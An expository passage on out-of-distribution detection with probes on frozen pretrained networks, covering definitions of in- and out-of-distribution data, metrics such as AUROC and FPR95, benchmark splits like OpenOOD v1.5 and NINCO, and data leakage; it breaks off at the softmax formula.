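# Out-of-distribution detection with learned representations and uncertainty estimates: experimental setups and results

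## What out-of-distribution detection asks of a probed model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the in-distribution (ID) data the model is meant to handle. An ordinary classifier sorts every input into a fixed list of classes and cannot reject one that belongs to none of them. Valdenegro-Toro calls this the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). For example, a model trained on cats and dogs works as though no other classes existed. An outlier is not necessarily OOD, because it can come from a thinly populated region of the ID distribution itself (Li, Lu and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025). A photograph of a three-legged dog, for instance, may be very odd without any change of distribution.

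Deep-learning work on this problem dates from about 2016, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed treating a low top probability from a classifier as a sign that an input may be out of distribution. Many newer experiments start from a large pretrained network and keep its weights fixed. This saves a lot of computing but makes "different from the training data" ambiguous, because there are at least two training sets: the one used to pretrain the network and the one used to train the probe.

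### A dog-versus-cat probe and a bird

In this example, the backbone is an image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose thousand classes include dozens of kinds of bird. Its weights stay fixed after training. For each photograph x, it produces a vector of activations φ(x), usually from one of its last layers, called the photograph's representation. A probe is a small classifier that learns a chosen concept from such representations alone. Here it learns to tell dogs from cats using, say, 40 labelled photographs, which are its observations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the representation's entries, using learned weights, and converts the sum into a probability of "dog".

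A cat-dog probe given a sparrow still returns a probability of "dog", because it has no other kind of output. That probability might be 0.5, but it might also be 0.97 if the sparrow's representation lies far on the dog side of the dividing line. Li and colleagues make the same point with an airplane, which a cat-dog classifier can label with confidence if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, even if it looks like neither.

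So detection needs a second number, the detection score S(x). For the sparrow, this could be the distance from its representation to the nearest of the 40 observations. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call x OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and ID otherwise. (Some methods reverse the score, with low values for OOD inputs.) The threshold λ is often the value that 95% of held-out dog and cat photographs score below, so setting it requires no OOD data.

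Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall that the best possible score in theory is the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x), the density of x under the OOD source divided by its density under the ID source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. A detector in use does not have the OOD density, so every practical score is a substitute for this ratio. The ratio also does not include the probe's chance of being wrong, so a good OOD detector need not be good at detecting the probe's mistakes.

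### The choices behind a result

A reported detection result depends on at least five choices: the in-distribution (ID) data, the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the layer that supplies the representation, the score, and the performance metric. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

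An experiment in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) shows most of these decisions clearly. In one comparison, the ID data are CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, and the OOD data are CIFAR-100, similar photographs in a hundred other classes. The backbone is DINOv3, a family of pretrained vision networks. The score is a representation's distance from the average ID representation, scaled by how much the ID representations vary in each direction. The experiment has no probe and uses the unlabelled ID images in place of a probe's observations.

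This set-up gives an AUROC of 0.864 with the smallest of three DINOv3 networks. Replacing CIFAR-100 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is alone enough to raise the AUROC to 0.997. Using the largest network with CIFAR-100 raises it to 0.970. The choice of score also matters, but less as the backbone grows. On a harder test with 200 ImageNet classes as ID, the same distance score averaged 0.707 with the smallest network, compared with 0.614 for a more elaborate score based on a diffusion model. With the largest network, the distance score averaged 0.887 and the diffusion-based score 0.882.

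In language experiments, researchers must also choose how to represent a whole sentence, because the model produces one vector per token. Barkley and colleagues averaged the vectors across the sentence. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant that includes some outside the assistant's listed functions, the distance score reached 0.791 with the older language model BERT and 0.903 with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.

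The image sets in this study have different resolutions, so a detector could achieve a high AUROC by picking up the blur of enlarged thumbnails. The researchers therefore shrank every image in the small-scale tests to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging it to the network's input size.

### Two meanings of "familiar"

Is the sparrow familiar? To the backbone, yes: it learned from thousands of bird photographs. But the probe's 40 observations contain no bird.

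For a classifier trained from scratch, the training data and the in-distribution (ID) data are the same, as when Zhang and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-10 and test it with CIFAR-10 as ID. With a pretrained model, the two can differ. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define OOD for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, without reference to its pretraining data, which is so broad that few ordinary photographs would be new to it. They count an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed. If the user lists only "dog" and "cat", a photograph of a sparrow is OOD, even if CLIP saw sparrows in pretraining.

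Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, keep both meanings and label each. Training runs in stages, each with its own data, and an input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may be common in the pretraining data but rare in the data later used to teach the model to follow instructions. If the model fails on such a request, the remedy is also different, because the model has failed to follow instructions and may already have the knowledge it needs. Fitting a probe is like adding another stage, with the observations as its data.

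Most experiments with frozen backbones test familiarity in the second, narrower sense. In the DINOv3 comparison, the ID set is whatever data the researchers gave the detector, and nobody checks what DINOv3 was trained on. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) also defines ID by the probe's observations, and gives dogs and cats as its example. However, its OOD images were uniform random noise, which is presumably unfamiliar to the backbone too, so the test cannot separate the two senses. Bird images could separate them, because the backbone was probably trained on birds while the probe was not.

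Experiments on whether inputs are familiar to the backbone itself are harder to build, because the pretraining data of large models are often secret or too big to search. One solution is to train a model on a known corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a character-level language model trained only on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typos, so the researchers control how far the text departs from the training data by putting one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. The other solution is to estimate how much the test data overlap with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open-source models have training data overlapping its images by no more than 5%. This estimate describes open-source models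 as a group, so it is weaker evidence about any particular model.

The two kinds of familiarity also interact. *In or Out?* (2023) takes ImageNet's thousand classes as ID and splits its OOD classes by whether they also appear in ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that many backbones see in pretraining. Most models and methods detected the OOD classes that appear there better than those that don't. Having seen birds may therefore make it easier to flag a bird as neither dog nor cat, presumably because the backbone has learned to represent birds separately. This evidence is thin, since one group had 9 classes and the other 55, and the paper warns that the groups differ in difficulty. *OpenPatch* (2023), a study of 3D objects, repeated its pretraining without any class related to the test classes, and detection got slightly worse. It attributes most of the drop to the smaller pretraining set.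 Still, neither result supports the worry that seeing OOD classes in pretraining makes them harder to detect.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

A semantic shift introduces classes absent from the ID data, such as sparrows. A covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class but not its correct label, as in a charcoal drawing of a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. In its driving examples, a system that encounters its first bicycle faces a semantic shift, while a system deployed at night faces a covariate shift and may recognise familiar objects less well.

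Sources differ on whether the drawing should set off the detector. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should label it as one. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very unlike the training dogs as OOD, including breeds missing from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability falls where the ID distribution has almost none. Read literally, this definition makes drawings OOD when the ID data are all photographs, but the benchmark files them under ID. Whether a detector that flags every drawing succeeds therefore depends on the standard used. Most benchmarks test semantic shift. Within it, they distinguish near-OOD data, which are hard to tell from the ID data (wolves, for the dog-versus-cat probe), from far-OOD data, which are easy to tell from it (handwritten digits).

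Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the label, while epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which predictor is right. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

A good probe should give a probability near 0.5 to a distant, half-hidden animal that people label "dog" about half the time, however many observations the probe is trained on. The sparrow may also get 0.5, because the 40 observations don't determine where the dividing line runs in that part of the space. The probability alone can't distinguish the two cases, which is why it is appealing to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, usually with a formula based on entropy. The half-hidden animal should score high on the aleatoric part and the sparrow on the epistemic part. The epistemic part could then serve as a detection score.

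### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

AUROC measures how often an OOD input scores higher than an ID input, so it needs no threshold. Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two OOD inputs score 4 and 7. The OOD input has the higher score in seven of the eight ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. This share equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold changes.

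AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. When OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. Treating ID as the positive class gives a different area. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, reports both versions and combines them into one number.

From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

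Papers differ on which class they call "positive", which changes what a false positive is. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the early detector ODIN, makes ID the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image accepted as ID. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) does the same. Zhang and colleagues make OOD the positive class. Under that labelling, a false positive would normally be a false alarm, and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines the metric accordingly, as the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. However, the label does not always show how the threshold is set. *OpenMIBOOD* calls OOD positive but sets its threshold where 95% of ID inputs are classified correctly.

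Changing which class counts as positive can change FPR95 a great deal, but it leaves AUROC the same if the score is reversed to match. Suppose a detector's ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Its AUROC is 0.91 with either class as positive. If ID is positive, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 25% of OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. If OOD is positive, the threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs also flags 61% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is 61%.

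AUROC and FPR95 can also rank OOD datasets differently by difficulty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) ran 21 detectors with ImageNet as ID against a range of OOD datasets and listed the best result on each. The best FPR95 depended heavily on the dataset, at 1.2% on a set of plant photographs and 65.0% on the paper's own new dataset. An older dataset, IN1k-OOD, was easier than the new one by FPR95 (48.2% against 65.0%) but slightly harder by AUROC (83.3% against 84.2%). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, found a similar mismatch in deployment, where a detector can rank abnormal moments above normal ones and still be slow to cross the set threshold.

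### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Apart from AUPR, none of these figures depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can matter more than anything else in use. Suppose the dog-versus-cat probe receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show birds and the rest show dogs or cats. If the threshold accepts 95% of the dogs and cats, the detector wrongly flags the other 5%, or 495 photographs. If it also catches 70% of the birds, it flags 565 photographs in total, of which 70 show birds, a precision of about 12%.

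The same detector looks quite different on other test sets:

| Test set | ID inputs | OOD inputs | False alarms | Hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds are 1% of inputs | 9,900 | 100 | 495 | 70 | 12% |
| Sizes of the ImageNet and NINCO test sets in *OpenOOD v1.5* | 45,000 | 5,879 | 2,250 | 4,115 | 65% |
| Balanced | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 3,500 | 93% |

FPR95 is 30% in every row, and the expected AUROC is also constant. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats this stability as an advantage of AUROC, and omits AUPR because its ID and OOD test sets are balanced. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection in graph data, warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Both points are right, since AUROC is a fair way to compare two detectors but poorly predicts how many alarms will be worth reading. AUPR changes with the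 rarity of OOD inputs, so its values cannot be compared across test sets. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of about 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.01 on the birds.

Researchers commonly use balanced test sets. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested OOD detection with Gaussian process probes on 128 ID and 128 OOD images in one setting and 1,024 of each in another. Accuracy is also a poor measure when OOD inputs are rare. On the 10,000 photographs, the detector is right 94.75% of the time, while a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

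To reach even 50% precision while still catching 70 birds, the detector could raise only 70 false alarms among 9,900 dogs and cats, a rate of 0.7% instead of the 5% allowed by the threshold above. A stricter threshold will usually miss some of those 70 birds as well. Whether 12% precision is acceptable depends on how much trouble each false alarm causes. Someone who can glance through 565 photographs may be happy with it, although they will still miss 30 birds.

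## Datasets and splits used to test detection

Many unfamiliar inputs besides sparrows could reach a dog-versus-cat probe, so an experimenter has to choose a few to test. The switch from CIFAR-100 to SVHN in the DINOv3 comparison showed how much this choice matters. Zhang and colleagues examined the datasets used in more than a hundred recent conference papers and found that the choices were inconsistent, which made results hard to compare. Their suite, *OpenOOD v1.5*, fixes the datasets in advance, and researchers were still using its splits in mid-2026.

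### The OpenOOD v1.5 splits

| ID data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | OOD validation | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 images from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
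| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 held-out OpenImage-O images | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Same as for ImageNet-200 | None |

ImageNet-1K is the standard thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset for researchers with less computing power. Tiny ImageNet contains reduced-size photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Textures contains images of patterned surfaces, and Places365 contains images of scenes. iNaturalist contains images of plants, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to lie outside ImageNet's classes. The training outliers are for methods that learn from examples of unfamiliar data, and most detectors don't use them.

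For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train on the official 50,000 images and divide the test images into 9,000 for testing and 1,000 for validation. For ImageNet-1K, they keep the 1.2 million training images unchanged so that the suite works with existing pretrained classifiers, and use 45,000 other images for testing and 5,000 for validation. The two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K are SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, and NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The near-OOD figure is an unweighted average over the two datasets, so each NINCO image counts about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image.

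The near and far groups are defined differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near CIFAR-10 because they also show single objects. Digits, textures and scenes are far because they differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level appearance. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort datasets this way. For example, a photograph of a wild flower is close to ImageNet's daisies but far from its fire engines. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the datasets by detector performance, with those on which detectors did worse in the near group. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) keep the same grouping in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

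On ImageNet, near-OOD is harder than far-OOD by construction, because the far-OOD datasets are ones that earlier detectors handled well. Park and colleagues measured how sharply a network's loss curves around its trained weights for each group of images, and on ImageNet-1K the curvature rose from ID to near-OOD to far-OOD. This gives the ordering some additional but fairly weak support, since the curvature comes from the same kind of classifier that the detectors use.

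### Leakage between training, tuning and testing

If a detector is trained on outliers from the same classes as the test outliers, it only has to recognise those classes, which is ordinary classification. The first version of OpenOOD allowed this overlap. In v1.5, the classes for outlier training, validation and testing never overlap. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR's classes, leaving 597 for outlier training. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find images that overlap with none of the test sets.

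Test images can resemble the training outliers even when the two sets share no classes. Outlier training helped mainly when there was such a resemblance, as with Tiny ImageNet, and did not seem to help with digits or textures. A good near-OOD score from a method trained with outliers may therefore not carry over to other unfamiliar data.

An OOD set can also contain ID images. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both include dogs, for example, so when CIFAR-10 is the ID set, a detector that correctly accepts a Tiny ImageNet dog as ID would be scored as wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 before using them as OOD sets for CIFAR.

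Tuning can also leak information from the test data, though less visibly. Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how strongly to clip large activations, and several early papers chose them using the test data, which inflates the results. *OpenOOD v1.5* allows tuning only on the validation images. Those images still come from the same sources as some of the test images (Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O), so a setting could in principle suit the look of a particular source.

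*OpenMIBOOD* separates validation and test data less strictly, as its validation images come from the same near-OOD datasets that it tests on. Its top method uses those images to learn how much weight to give each layer of the network, and averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on near-OOD data, against 0.807 for the runner-up. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, refitted the weights using one OOD dataset at a time. The early layers got most of the weight with some medical data, and the deeper layers with ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, which share an ID set and an OOD group, led to different weights. A detector tuned this way may work very well when the user can collect examples of the OOD data it will face, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect kinds of data the user didn't anticipate.

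### Mislabelled OOD images and NINCO

*In or Out?* checked 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet by eye to see how many contained ID objects. Something from an ImageNet-1K class appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants.

Some of these errors come from the class lists. The Places class "hayfield" overlaps with ImageNet's "hay", and SSB-hard includes rainbow lorikeets although ImageNet has lorikeets. Others come from individual photographs, such as a plane in a picture filed under "sky", or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

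These errors penalise good detectors most. One image shows a flying fox in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted against it. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, and got credit for rejecting the image. On another dataset, Species, removing the images with ID objects lowered the share of wrongly accepted images by 25.6 percentage points for the top-probability score and by 33.2 points for a distance score. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained an ID object.

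The ImageNet near-OOD group in *OpenOOD v1.5* consists of SSB-hard and NINCO. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images are actually ID, and a perfect detector scores them like other ID images, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 0.584 + 0.416/2, or about 0.79. Its FPR95 would be about 40%, since it would accept 95% of the mislabelled images. These limits are rough, because an ID object in the background may not score like one in the middle of the picture. Still, a near-OOD AUROC in the high 0.70s on ImageNet is not as poor as it looks, and the result on NINCO alone is more informative than the average over both datasets.

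NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Its creators inspected every image themselves, using a network's top five predictions to help them remember the thousand ID classes, and removed any image that was ambiguous. They chose the 64 classes to be varied and difficult, so the set is not a random sample of the images a classifier might receive. More than half of the classes come from Species.

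Because NINCO's images are sorted by class, they also reveal failures on individual classes that an average can hide. The best detector in the study accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as ID, usually as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, usually as bagels. The paper therefore recommends reporting results for each class.

Even a clean OOD set can give misleading results. LSUN-R and TIN-R, which early papers used with CIFAR, contain obvious resizing artefacts, so a detector can separate them from CIFAR without relying on what the images show. Zhang and colleagues exclude both sets. They also object to ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled with high confidence. This selection biases comparisons against the top-probability score.

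### Held-out classes, synthetic images and specialised domains

Splitting one dataset into ID and OOD classes avoids most of the differences that come from using separate sources. Work on open-set recognition, which has essentially the same goal as OOD detection, often uses six CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the other four as OOD. The images then differ in content but hardly at all in resolution or style, though the problem is very small. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar setup with higher-resolution images, using ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. ImageNet-10 has ten ImageNet classes that mirror those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 has twenty classes close in meaning to those in ImageNet-10.

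Random noise is much easier to produce, and the Gaussian process probe experiment used it. Failing to detect noise is a bad sign, but detecting it may not predict success on other images. *In or Out?* adds 17 kinds of synthetic image to NINCO, including plain black, white and grey ones. A detector fails one of these "unit tests" if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Two scores that did well on natural photographs accepted every black, white and grey image when combined with a ConvNeXt network. CLIP, used without further training, did well on the unit tests but was not competitive on NINCO. Synthetic images are good for finding broken detectors, and a failing camera may well send a black frame, but they are poor for ranking detectors that work.

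Since 2025, two benchmarks have tested detection entirely within specialised domains. *OpenMIBOOD* has 14 datasets in three groups: microscope images of tumours, videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. In the surgery group, the classifier identifies instruments in smoke-free frames. Frames with smoke count as covariate-shifted ID, other operations with other instruments as near-OOD, and bowel polyps and eye surgery as far-OOD.

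*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains 3.1 million images of small objects photographed as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The images cover 444 classes, mostly foods. One of the four ID tasks is to distinguish 12 varieties of wheat. Other foods are near-OOD, and non-food items such as glass and stones are far-OOD. An "extreme" group contains ordinary photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and a synthetic group imitates camera faults and corrupted data.

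The extreme group, with images as unlike wheat grains as landscapes, was easy for the best of 22 methods. With the threshold set to keep 95% of ID images, that method accepted 36% of near-OOD images, 20% of far-OOD images and none of the extreme ones, averaged over the tasks. The top-probability score, which uses only the classifier's output, accepted 69%, 61% and 57%, so distance in meaning made surprisingly little difference to it. Even the best method had some odd failures, such as accepting 91% of wood pellets on the almond task.

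Krumpl and colleagues also argue that a factory cannot throw away 5% of its good almonds, so they set a second threshold that keeps 99% of ID images. At that threshold, the best method accepted 55% of near-OOD images. Setting a threshold this strict takes a lot of data. The almond task has about 2,700 ID test images, so its threshold depends on about 27 of them. The largest task has about 104,400 test images.

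The best-performing method also changes with the domain. The layer-weighting method that came first on *OpenMIBOOD* scored 0.497, which is chance level, on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD group in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Its success on medical images depended heavily on equipment. It had trouble detecting a tumour type imaged at the same institution and with the same scanner as the ID data, but separated another tumour type almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution also changed. If new diseases in a benchmark mostly come with new scanners, a method can score well by detecting the change of scanner rather than the disease.

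### The disagreement over covariate shift

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that researchers agreed on how to treat semantic shift but not covariate shift. Papers either left altered images of known classes out of the test or counted them as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu argued that counting them as OOD contradicts machine learning's basic aim of generalising beyond the training data. They proposed "full-spectrum" detection, in which the detector should accept a corrupted image of a known class, such as a dog, as ID.

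The full-spectrum version of *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps the same OOD sets and adds three collections to the ID test set. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five severity levels, and Zhang and colleagues sample 10,000 images from it. ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

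On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors. It dropped from 0.760 to 0.608 for the top-probability score and from 0.729 to 0.662 for the method with the smallest loss. Training the classifier on more varied versions of its images helped a little, and the best combination reached 0.697. Zhang and colleagues think that detectors should do better here, partly because a system that refuses to answer on flagged images loses the benefit of a robust classifier.

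In the same results, however, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary test images to 54% on the full-spectrum ID set, so it must be below 54% on the altered images alone. Many of the "false alarms" are therefore images that the classifier gets wrong, and flagging them is useful to someone who wants to avoid wrong answers.

*OpenMIBOOD* rejects the merger for a similar reason. Medical training data are scarce, so a hospital may be unable to make its classifier work on every scanner and will want to know when the scanner has changed. The benchmark therefore separately tests how well detectors distinguish covariate-shifted images from ID images. CT scans of the same patients have the same diagnoses as the MRI scans, which would make them ID under the rule about labels, but the benchmark treats them as near-OOD because nobody should expect an MRI classifier to read them.

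Other work counts both shifts as OOD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does so and then tries to tell them apart, on the grounds that different shifts carry different risks and call for different responses. Some uncertainty benchmarks also use ImageNet-C as their OOD data. A detector that flags every corrupted image of a dog can therefore rank near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on another. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats the two shifts as separate detection problems, which seems the cleanest solution, though it requires building two detectors.

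### What detectors react to: the ImageNet-OOD study

If detectors respond mainly to appearance, some of their apparent success with new classes may come from differences in image collection. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of 31,807 images from 637 classes. All the images come from ImageNet-21K, so they share the ID data's collection process. The researchers removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet uses. They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap in ways the hierarchy does not record ("herbivore" includes cattle, for example). They then spent 20 hours selecting from the remaining classes by hand and six more reviewing the images.

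Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. With OpenImage-O as the OOD set, the top-probability score had an average AUROC of 0.846 and the best newer score had 0.901, a gain of 0.055. With ImageNet-OOD, the averages were 0.798 and 0.807, a gain of only 0.009.

The next test compared altered images of known classes (ImageNet-R) directly with ordinary images of new classes (ImageNet-OOD). The top-probability score was close to chance at 0.480, and the other eight scores ranged from 0.350 to 0.462. These detectors usually rated a painting of a known object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one.

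To check whether distance from the training data explained the detectors' response to paintings, Yang and colleagues divided both datasets into subsets and measured each subset's distance from ImageNet-1K using a separate network never trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, the newer detectors still reacted more strongly to the changes of style.

The most informative control used networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned from no data, so nothing should be ID or OOD for it, and a sound detector should score 0.5, which is chance. The detectors nonetheless classified blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, though they stayed at chance on ImageNet-OOD. This check takes almost no compute, and any experiment with frozen representations could include it. If the detector works about as well on an untrained backbone as on a trained one, the OOD set differs from the ID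 set in some superficial way.

The study also separates two kinds of detection. In new-class detection, an image is OOD if its class is new. In failure detection, it is OOD if the classifier gets it wrong. A score based on the classifier's largest raw output was slightly better than the top-probability score at new-class detection on ImageNet-OOD (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at failure detection (0.841 against 0.869). Its gain in new-class detection came from giving more ID-like scores to known images that the classifier had mislabelled, not from spotting new classes better.

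The networks were all convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K, so the results may not hold for today's large backbones. ImageNet-OOD also contains no living things, so it can't test how a detector would treat an animal such as a sparrow.

Yang and colleagues also point out that a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. The training data don't determine whether a cat is then a new class or an unusual member of the "animal" class, so an experimenter who calls cats OOD is deciding what the concept was meant to be. This problem is worse for probes than for thousand-class classifiers because most probes have only two labels.

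### Text benchmarks: CLINC150 and SST

Among text datasets, CLINC150 comes closest to a test with held-out classes. It contains 22,500 short requests to a virtual assistant, spread evenly over 150 intents such as transferring money or booking a flight, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of them. The test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. All are short and in everyday language, so a detector gets little help from style and must rely on what the user is asking for. Of the remaining out-of-scope requests, 100 are for training and 100 for validation. Learning from these gives a detector an advantage of the kind that *OpenOOD v1.5* forbids, so results with and without them are not comparable.

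Cross-corpus tests take the ID text from one source and the OOD text from another. The ID text is often the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative in the two-class version. The OOD text may be newsgroup posts or picture captions. These differ from film reviews in topic, length, punctuation and vocabulary, and a detector can use any of these differences. High scores are therefore less impressive than on CLINC150, just as they are less impressive with SVHN than with CIFAR-100.

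As in the dog-and-vehicle example, whether an input is OOD depends on how the probe's concept is defined. For a model that rates how positive a film review is, Zhang and colleagues count a sentence unrelated to films as OOD. But a restaurant review can be positive too. It is a covariate shift that the probe should handle if the concept is sentiment, but it is OOD if the concept is the sentiment of film reviews.

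### When the backbone has already seen the "unseen" classes

All these splits control the data used to train the classifier, probe or detector, but usually not the data used to pretrain a backbone. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both come from ImageNet-21K, which many backbones are pretrained on. Krumpl and colleagues warn that such pretraining may inflate scores on ImageNet-OOD, which is partly why they used images from a sorting machine for *ICONIC-444*. Fine-grained datasets of bird species or aircraft types have the same weakness, because they are small and researchers often need ImageNet-pretrained networks to use them.

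The practice is still common. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, ran the *OpenOOD v1.5* splits on 38 frozen backbones, including DINOv2 and CLIP. They fitted their detector on ID data only, which followed the rule against learning from outliers, but the backbones' pretraining was not restricted in this way. This is a milder leak than training on labelled outliers, because pretraining doesn't identify which classes will later count as OOD. But the backbone may have learned to represent those classes well, which can help a detector.

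Seeing OOD test classes during ImageNet-21K pretraining seems to give a model little advantage in detecting them. *In or Out?* found that most models detected OOD classes from ImageNet-21K better than other OOD classes, but when it compared a model with ImageNet-21K pretraining to one without, it found no substantial difference in how they treated the overlapping classes. Those classes may simply be easier to detect. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K did improve detection on NINCO as a whole, but only one of NINCO's 64 classes came from ImageNet-21K's own images, so the improvement more likely comes from better representations in general than from memory of the test classes.

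The fur seals show that a detector can fail to reject a class even when its underlying model saw that class in pretraining. ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, and a vision transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K recognised the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals 92% of the time. Yet a detector built on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with the thousand ImageNet-1K classes as ID, accepted 98% of them as ID.

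This kind of overlap can be acceptable when testing a probe, as long as the result isn't taken as evidence about inputs that are also new to the backbone. Even *ICONIC-444* needs some care, because its extreme OOD group includes ImageNet photographs. For a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, those may be closer to the pretraining data than any other images in the benchmark.

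## Detection scores computed from frozen representations

A detector failed to flag the Galápagos fur seals even though a closely related network could classify them correctly, so a detector needs both a good representation and a score that makes use of it. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, some based on the classifier's outputs and others on distances between representations. In every formula below, a higher value means a more OOD-like input.

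### Scores from the classifier's outputs

For each class c, a classifier produces a raw number z_c(x), called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

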